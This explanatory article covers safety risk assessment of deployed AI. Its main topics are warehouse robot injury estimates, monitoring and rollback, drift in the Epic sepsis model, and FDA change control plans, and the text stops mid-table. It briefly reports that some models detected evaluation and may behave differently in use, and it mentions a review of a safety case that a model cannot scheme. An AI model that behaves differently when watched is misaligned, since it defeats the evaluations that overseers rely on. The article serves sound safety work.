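# Safety risk assessment of AI systems in use: detecting unsafe performance and managing changes

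## What operational risk means and how it is assessed

Safety risk assessment of AI systems in use means estimating how often and how severely a deployed system may injure people or damage property, and deciding what to do when that estimate changes. It applies to software that warns hospital staff about a patient, self-driving cars, chatbots, and software agents that carry out tasks on a company's computers. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so no document specifies what the system should do in every situation.

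Much of the method comes from older engineering. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, hold that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems but need additions. One older practice suits AI poorly, however. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the justification for calling a conventional machine safe is largely settled once the machine has met its fixed requirements, and engineers revisit it at the next design change or certification. An AI product may run on a language model that another company maintains and updates, so its owner cannot count on the tested version staying in place. The product's surroundings also change. An assessment can therefore become wrong within months even if the company changes nothing.

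### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For an AI system, a hazard is usually a state or a behaviour, such as a warehouse robot driving on with a person in its path. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from a research centre at the University of York, describe a hazard as a condition that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions. By that definition, the robot's behaviour is a hazard even when nobody is hurt, because an accident could happen without any further failure if someone took an ordinary step forward.

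Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC split the probability into three parts: how much contact people have with the hazard, how often the hazardous event then occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. The York glossary defines risk as severity multiplied by probability. Defining it as a "combination" instead lets a regulator treat a rare disaster more strictly than multiplication would suggest.

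ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry tolerable risk. They advise drafters to avoid using "safe" as a label because readers tend to take it as a promise that there is no risk.

Every estimate of risk holds for particular conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work, such as road types and weather for a car or patient groups for a medical model. McDermid and colleagues prefer the term "operational domain model" because the idea applies beyond vehicles. They point out that a humanoid robot that assists residents of a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but its hazards are different. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* describes a driverless airport shuttle whose front laser sensor fails. An analyst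 cannot judge how serious the failure is without knowing the junctions and pedestrian crossings on the route, the other traffic, and what happens if heavy rain starts during the journey.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from safety engineers at the University of York, sets out a typical one. Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This rests on two further claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe when it leaves that context or a human takes over. To support the first of these, the developers must show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with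 each of them. The guidance covers work before the system enters service and excludes "operational safety management", the work of later years. Because the main claim also covers those years, someone has to make sure it stays true after the system enters service.

### The assessment cycle

A hypothetical robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. The risk assessment starts with a list of hazards from the robot's intended use and from any misuse its makers could reasonably foresee, such as workers riding on it. The robot might drop a load, block a fire exit, overheat while charging, or fail to detect a person. Only the failure to detect a person is relevant here.

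The next step is to estimate frequency and severity. The robot meets people 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. It fails to detect one person in 100,000. One failure in 50 injures somebody; in the other 49 the person steps aside or the robot happens to pass clear. For one robot, then:

73,000 meetings × 1/100,000 = 0.73 failures a year

0.73 failures × 1/50 = about 0.015 injuries a year

The manufacturer has 500 of these robots at work, which makes 7.3 injuries a year.

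The company should decide what level of risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate. Suppose it sets a limit of ten injuries a year across all 500 robots, roughly as many as the forklift trucks they replaced used to cause. The estimate of 7.3 is within that limit only because the company changed the design after an earlier round of the cycle. The first design had no bumper to cut the motor on contact, so one failure in 20 caused an injury, and the same calculation gave 18 injuries a year. The bumper is a safeguard, and the 7.3 injuries a year that remain are the residual risk.

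ISO/IEC rank design changes first among safeguards, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. For example, separate aisles for robots would prevent most encounters between robots and people, whereas a bumper can fail and people may ignore a warning sign. Designers also have to check that a safeguard against one risk does not create another. A robot that brakes hard for every shadow, for instance, may drop its load.

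Real acceptance criteria are harder to write than "ten a year". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles designed to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads become safer than they would otherwise have been. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on those principles, argues that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also says that expecting no collisions at all is unrealistic. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines with such sensors, but industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher one. The government now proposes to judge vehicles by behaviours that examiners can test before release, such as anticipating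 hazards and obeying traffic rules. These behaviours do not provide a number to compare with a yearly count of injuries, and the requirement for safer roads will eventually need one.

The cycle starts again whenever the evidence or the system changes. Suppose the manufacturer sends out an update that helps the robots find their way faster but accidentally triples the rate at which they fail to detect people. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that behaviour which was acceptable before an update is worse after it.

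| | Failures a year, before | Failures a year, after | Injuries a year, before | Injuries a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| A site with five robots | 3.7 | 11 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| All 500 robots | 365 | 1,095 | 7.3 | 22 |

The fleet is now far over its limit, but hardly anyone working at a single site could tell. At a site with five robots, the expected gap between injuries shrinks from about 14 years to about four and a half, so the manager may well leave the job before one happens. Across the fleet, failures rise from one a day to three a day. Anyone looking at fleet-wide data would see that increase within a week or two, provided the robots or the staff record failures that hurt nobody. Injury reports alone would reveal the change slowly, even to the manufacturer, because there is about one chance in six that the first month after the update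 passes without an injury anywhere in the fleet.

### Where new danger comes from

A system in use can become more dangerous, or turn out to have always been more dangerous than people thought, for three reasons. The right repair depends on which reason applies.

An AI system's surroundings may change while its software stays the same. If every warehouse takes on seasonal staff and each robot meets people 400 times a day instead of 200, the expected injuries double to 14.6 a year, which is over the limit, even though each robot works as well as before. If the company adds a night shift under dimmer lamps, the camera images will differ from those the developers used to train the model. This change in the data is called distribution shift, or drift, and analysts can look for it with statistical tests.

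The system itself may change, most obviously through an update. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that an AI system may also perform differently once someone connects it to another tool, such as a web browser. Some systems keep learning during use, so their behaviour changes without a new release.

A hazard may also have been present from the first day without anyone having come across it. Suppose the robot cannot detect a person crouching behind a pallet in reflective film, and this scene comes up once in ten million encounters with people. A single robot would come across it about once in 137 years, but a fleet of 500, with 36.5 million encounters a year between them, would come across it three or four times a year. Testing before release is unlikely to find such a case. Even showing with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than one person in 100,000 requires about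 300,000 encounters without a miss, which would take a single robot about four years and the fleet about three days.

Early tests have other problems besides their size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. Such models may behave differently in ordinary use.

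Going back to the previous software fixes a regression, but the old version would also miss the crouching worker. Every existing version may fail in dim lighting, in which case the company has to keep the robots off the night shift, or buy lamps, until a retrained model is ready.

### What to monitor

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6 Handling change during operation* says that autonomous systems can be expected to undergo more changes that nobody could predict during development than traditional systems do. Operators cannot monitor everything, so the Centre's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems) uses the safety case to determine what they need to monitor. The safety case relies on assumptions and a described context. Operators need to monitor any assumption or aspect of that context that must hold for the system to be safe and could stop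 holding during operation. The guidance gives the example of visual sensors that require a minimum level of light.

For the warehouse robot, the list follows almost directly from the calculation above: 200 meetings a day, one miss in 100,000, one injury in 50 misses, and the lighting and software version for which those figures hold. The colour of the floor doesn't need monitoring unless the argument depends on it.

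The method finds only assumptions that somebody wrote down. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that in many existing safety cases, engineers took the context for granted and left assumptions implicit, so working out what a change affects takes "detective work". Even a careful list of assumptions would not include the worker behind the pallet, and for that kind of hazard an operator depends on reports of accidents and near misses.

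*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the lighting, this might mean a light sensor that takes a reading every second, a minimum brightness, a drop to walking pace within one second of brightness falling below that minimum, and a shift supervisor who decides when normal speed resumes. The deadline matters as much as the threshold because an alarm that arrives after a collision is too late to prevent it. The paper also recommends watching for slow decline, such as staff having to step in more often, even when no single event counts as a failure. Monitors can also fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or more alerts than people can read.

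How to choose a safe response to a change is less settled. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes* states that the right response depends on the change, and that handing control back to an operator may be safest in one case and unsafe in another. For example, a person who has not been watching cannot take over a moving machine in half a second. The entry's "practical guidance" section contains only the words "To be determined".

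The safety case also needs defined conditions for reassessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, recommends that developers write down in advance which events, such as a model update or a wider deployment, require a reassessment, and the limits beyond which the case no longer holds. Otherwise, it warns, even a well-built case "degrades silently". The warehouse case would state that it covers one software version, on the day shift, at up to 200 meetings a day.

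### One unit or the whole fleet

Some monitoring happens inside a single unit, where a component called a runtime monitor checks the AI system while it works and can trigger a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour such as slowing down or stopping. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the model's training data. Such a monitor can act within moments, but it cannot detect that 40 other units had the same problem that week.

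Field monitoring means collecting and reviewing data from all deployed copies. The same review describes ACR Assess-AI, which tracks the performance of medical imaging AI across multiple healthcare facilities and adds expert review and follow-up investigation to the automated checks. Field monitoring is too slow to stop a robot that is about to hit someone, but only field monitoring can reveal a rise from one failure a day to three. Regulators have begun to require it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully autonomous driving oblige manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment. The practice is newer for AI in general. Rao and colleagues found that stakeholders agreed monitoring was needed, but validated methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early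 stage.

### Restriction, rollback and staged rollout

When monitoring shows that a risk has passed its limit, the operator can act before anyone understands the cause. The operator can restrict use of the system, for example by allowing it to run only on the day shift, only at walking pace, or only in aisles without people. The operator can also roll the system back to an earlier version. Rollback is quick, but the earlier version may no longer suit the surroundings, and any faults the update had fixed will return.

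A permanent repair usually means new software, which could introduce a regression. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, therefore requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains.

A staged rollout limits the damage if that approval turns out to be mistaken. The manufacturer releases the update to a small share of units, monitors them, and widens the release if the results are good. The share has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If 25 of the 500 robots had received the faulty update for four weeks, they would have missed about four people, compared with 1.4 under the old software. At the old rate, chance alone produces four or more misses about one time in 20. With 100 robots, the expected number of misses would have been 17,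 compared with fewer than six under the old software, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. However, the larger trial would also have led to more injuries over the four weeks, an expected 0.34 compared with 0.08 for 25 robots. Updating all 500 at once would have led to about 1.7.

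## A sepsis warning model whose patients changed

It is often unclear whether an AI system in a hospital was wrong, whereas everybody can see the failure when a warehouse robot hits someone. A patient who stays well after a warning may never have been in danger, or may have stayed well because staff acted on the warning.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

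### What the first version missed

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

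With the alert threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. Only 843 of the alerts, about 12%, were correct. Staff therefore had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, assuming they responded only to the first alert in each stay. If they reassessed a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors had recognised most of the 843 cases themselves, and only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics.

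In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors were already noticing. Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alerts. The threshold does affect the number of alerts, but it doesn't affect the AUC, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed.

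### The switch-off in April 2020

Michigan's test used data from before the pandemic, so COVID-19 did not cause the model's weakness there. In 2020 the patients changed as well. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients.

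Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to a change in the patients, whose fevers no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as they had before. One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Their study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether they were.

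It was reasonable for Michigan to pause the model without first proving that it had got worse. Hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and nurses on a crowded ward can't follow up every alert, even if all are right. The hospital later turned the model back on and was still using version 1 for live alerts when it moved to version 2 in late 2024.

### How version 2 performs

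Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can train or tune it on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 visits to four US health systems, including Michigan. Version 2 did better at every site, but its AUC was lowest at Michigan (0.82), where only 13% of its alerts were correct. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia one of 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital may perform very differently.

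The comparison also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing staff its scores. They also cite a 2025 emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi, in which version 2 reached an AUC of 0.90 and version 1 reached 0.77. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the general version, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston.

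| Study | Version | Visits or stays | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

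The studies define sepsis differently and set different thresholds, so only the two rows from Wong, Currey and colleagues compare the versions directly.

All these figures use one result per patient stay, usually based on the highest score, but nurses see alerts as they come. When Tuttle and colleagues checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six when they counted by patient. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend doing so. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Local training seems to help, as Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours.

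### Detecting drift

A model like this one learns how inputs such as temperature and heart rate relate to sepsis. The inputs can drift without changing that relationship, for example if a hospital starts to admit older patients. The relationship itself can also drift, even when the inputs look familiar. If Finlayson and colleagues are right about COVID-19, a patient with a given fever had a different chance of bacterial sepsis in April 2020 than in January.

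To look for drift in the inputs, an analyst compares a reference sample from a period when the model worked acceptably with a sample of recent patients. The analyst measures the difference between them and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. For a measurement such as temperature, the analyst can use the Cramér–von Mises test, which finds the share of patients at or below each value in each sample and adds up the squared differences between the two shares. For a yes-or-no quantity, comparing two percentages is enough.

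Averaged across the 24 hospitals, a hospital had about 425 patients on a given day in the week before its first COVID-19 case, and 37 of them (8.7%) set off an alert. Two weeks later, 38 of 358 patients did (10.6%). Chance would produce a difference that large more than a third of the time, so one day's patients would not have revealed a change. After another two weeks, when Michigan's nurses were already complaining, the count was 57 of 276 (20.7%). Chance would produce a rise that large from the original 8.7% less than once in 100,000 times.

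A larger sample would have exposed the change sooner, but it takes longer to collect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for satellite images. Detection generally improved with larger samples, though the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with the smallest sample tested.

Version 2 uses 66 inputs. If the hospital tests each one separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it should expect about three false alarms per round even when nothing has changed. Separate tests can also miss a change in how inputs occur together, such as fever becoming common in patients with normal blood pressure.

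### A control chart for alerts

A two-sample test compares two fixed periods, while a control chart follows a quantity as each new result arrives and raises an alarm when that quantity leaves its normal range. Factories have long used control charts, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals apply them to AI. The charts are meant to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation, which no one needs to act on.

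The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is good at finding small lasting changes. Suppose 12% of a hospital's sepsis alerts are normally correct, as at Michigan, and the hospital wants to know if the share falls to 6%. After each alert, staff establish whether the patient had sepsis and add a number to a running total. The number is the logarithm of how much more probable that result would be at 6% than at 12%:

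correct alert: ln(0.06/0.12) = −0.693

false alert: ln(0.94/0.88) = +0.066

If the total would drop below zero, staff set it to zero. Otherwise a long period of good performance would lower the total so far that it would hide a later decline.

While 12% of alerts are correct, about seven false alerts come between one correct alert and the next. They add roughly 0.48, and the correct one takes off 0.69, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 6% there are nearly 16 false alerts for each correct one. They add about 1.03, more than the correct alert removes, and the total climbs. The average gain per alert is

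0.06 × (−0.693) + 0.94 × 0.066 = 0.0204

With the alarm set at 4, detection takes roughly 4/0.0204 = 196 alerts. (The average is nearer 160 if the total starts at zero, because the resets cancel some of the losses.) At Michigan, the model raised a first alert in about 22 stays a day, so 196 alerts would take about nine days. A small hospital with two such alerts a day would wait more than three months.

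A lower alarm threshold shortens the wait but produces more false alarms. The numbers below assume 22 alerts a day.

| Alarm threshold | Alerts needed to detect the fall | Time | Average alerts between false alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 147 | 7 days | 900 | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 196 | 9 days | 2,600 | 4 months |
| 5 | 245 | 11 days | 7,500 | 11 months |

Each step up in the threshold adds about two days to the wait for an alarm and makes false alarms roughly three times rarer. A threshold of 5 looks like a good trade-off for a large hospital, but it would add nearly a month to the wait at the small one.

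This chart covers only patients who set off alerts. If the model began to miss more sepsis while the share of correct alerts stayed at 12%, the total would stay near zero. Because missed cases were the larger problem at Michigan, a hospital also needs to count sepsis among patients who did not set off an alert.

### Harmless drift and late outcomes

Input drift does not always make a model worse. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that every method it tested could tell tissue images from other hospitals apart from those of the home hospital. However, the size of the difference did not reliably predict whether the model's tumour classification would get worse.

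*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for nursing visits. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The shift was caused by a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. A new kit changes the recorded numbers without changing anybody's health, and the effect on the model depends on how heavily it relies on that test.

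An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The hospital can look for a cause, prioritize the inputs that most affect the score, and have clinicians review a sample of recent cases. It can also test for harm directly. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares the model's running error with its error under normal conditions and raises an alarm only if the increase is excessive.

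Measuring error requires true outcomes, which arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners monitor inputs because of this delay, despite their weak link to actual performance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a substitute. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital can check how well it predicts five-day survival. The substitute need not be exact, since a false alarm here leads only to an investigation.

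Even the final diagnosis of sepsis depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, with the AUC ranging from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changes its definition will therefore see a jump on its chart that the model did not cause. It should keep one definition for monitoring and recalculate the baseline if that definition changes.

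### When treatment hides a correct warning

Suppose the model issues alerts for 200 patients, 24 of whom (the usual 12%) would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff respond, and 12 of the 24 never develop it. The records then show 12 correct alerts out of 200, or 6%. The chart described above would raise an alarm, although the model is as accurate as before and has helped prevent 12 cases of sepsis. A hospital that concluded the model had become less accurate might switch off a useful system.

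Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model whose real accuracy stayed constant. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%.

The Epic model can also appear more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a patient who may not have sepsis can be recorded as a case, making a false alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced version 2.

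The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy in that group. But once staff rely on the alerts, withholding them may put those patients at risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines a simpler approach that withholds no alerts and monitors only untreated patients, since treatment has not altered their outcomes. This gets harder as staff come to trust the model, because few high-risk patients go untreated. The paper's simulations explore how too much trust may delay detection.

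Untreated patients also differ from treated ones. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) corrects for this by weighting the untreated patients. If patients of a certain kind have a one-in-four chance of going untreated, each untreated one counts four times. To estimate those chances, the hospital first has to study how its doctors treat patients once they can see the model's predictions. The correction fails if doctors treat every patient of some kind, which is more likely with a more accurate model.

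Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and put them back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in sepsis rate due to the model ÷ share of patients with alerts)

In the example above, the alerts lowered the sepsis rate by 12 in 1,000, a change of −0.012, and 20% of patients had alerts. The method gives 0.06 − (−0.012/0.2) = 0.12, which is the true share. The −0.012 is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for every important reason why doctors treat some patients and not others. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's software makes one every 15 minutes.

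The share of patients without alerts who stay free of sepsis remains a fair measure if the model influences doctors only through its alerts. In that case, the model does not affect these patients' treatment. A hospital can monitor this share without correction, and doing so would reveal some of the missed cases that a chart of alerts leaves out. For a longer-term remedy, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* favours building models that predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment.

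### What hospitals monitor

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists (2026), gives detailed instructions for monitoring AI that reads medical images. It asks each department to name a person responsible for monitoring and to keep an inventory of its AI products and their current software versions. UK regulations already require such an inventory for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The College says departments should also check whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.

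The College recommends regularly auditing the AI's accuracy against laboratory results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and against the radiologist's report otherwise. Departments should also track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, which is quick to count because nobody has to decide each time who was right. If disagreement about collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, for example, the department might review the affected cases and watch that finding more closely until it knew the cause.

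Staff should report any event that injured a patient, nearly did so, or affected a diagnosis or treatment. They should report it through the hospital's system and to the national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, whether or not the supplier is involved. The College also wants departments to share audit results so that others using the same product learn about faults early.

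It recommends particular care after updates, including updates to other equipment. At one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade changed the contrast and processing of the mammograms. Although nobody had altered the AI, its recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The rate returned to what clinicians expected after the site set a new threshold for the upgraded images.

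Many hospitals fall well short of this. Wong, Currey and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for analysing drift, reports that developers and users of clinical AI often skip that analysis and rely on past accuracy figures. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the Epic model before hospitals used it, and that no formal system monitors the model's safety across sites.

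Some hospitals do much more. Before deciding whether to show staff any alerts, Mass General Brigham calculated version 2's accuracy each week for more than five months and found no drift. But Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after version 2 came out.

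## Approving changes to medical AI in advance

Epic could replace version 1 of its sepsis model without asking a regulator, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review the model. But companies whose software counts as a medical device need the FDA's permission to sell it, and they usually need permission again before a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Most AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

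This works well for a device that rarely changes. But when drift makes a model less accurate, the usual repair is to retrain it on newer data. If every retraining requires a new application, the maker has a reason to put it off. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the FDA's answer to this problem, described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

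The FDA lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for an AI device. The agency reissued the recommendations in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the three parts that a plan must have under the reissued version.

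### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the maker plans. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining to improve accuracy or supporting another brand of scanner. For each one, the maker states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, but it suggests that makers limit how far such a model may change.

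For each change, the modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against specified pass marks, and release the update to users.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests will control those risks. It also has to consider the changes together, because a model retrained for one group of patients and then adapted to a new sensor might fail in a way that neither change would cause alone.

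The recommendations are not binding, but if a company departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", so selling it is illegal and the FDA can seize it.

### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the ones below are invented.

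Suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity). The plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms and allows sensitivity to drop by at most three percentage points, to 87%. Statisticians call this allowance a non-inferiority margin.

The maker collects new recordings and divides them into three sets. It trains the model on one, uses another to choose between candidate versions, and keeps the third, the test set, away from the developers. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, since a model may perform well only at hospitals whose data it was trained on. The maker also needs a reference standard, a method for deciding which patients became unstable, such as a review of each record by three specialists.

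The test set contains 1,000 emergencies, and the retrained model detects 895 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.6% to 91.4%. The whole interval lies above 87%, so the model passes, provided false alarms have fallen as well. If the model had detected 179 of only 200 emergencies, its measured sensitivity would have been the same, but the interval would have run from 85.3% to 93.7% and the model would have failed.

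The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the maker compared it only with the latest, each update could lower sensitivity by another three points, to 75% after five updates. Researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. In simulations from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under simple approval rules that did not limit the overall chance of error. Rules that did limit it kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

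Once the model passes, the maker releases it as the plan describes. For example, the software might install the update only while no patient is connected, and a technician might then check that the alarm still sounds. The maker updates the labelling with the new accuracy figures and the data behind them, tells users what has changed, and gives the new version its own device identifier where the rules require one. It then monitors injuries and accuracy, including accuracy in particular groups of patients. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling back the update.

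### When the plan does not apply

Suppose instead that the retrained model halves the number of false alarms but detects only 880 of the 1,000 emergencies. The confidence interval runs from 86% to 90%, so the model misses the criterion. The FDA recommends that every protocol commit the maker to recording such a failure and not releasing the change. Some nurses might prefer a model with slightly lower sensitivity and half the false alarms, but the maker cannot release it under this plan. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted recordings.

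A better model can also fall outside the plan. In another version of the FDA's example, the maker finds that its retrained software can predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. It needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
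|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms with sensitivity inside the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
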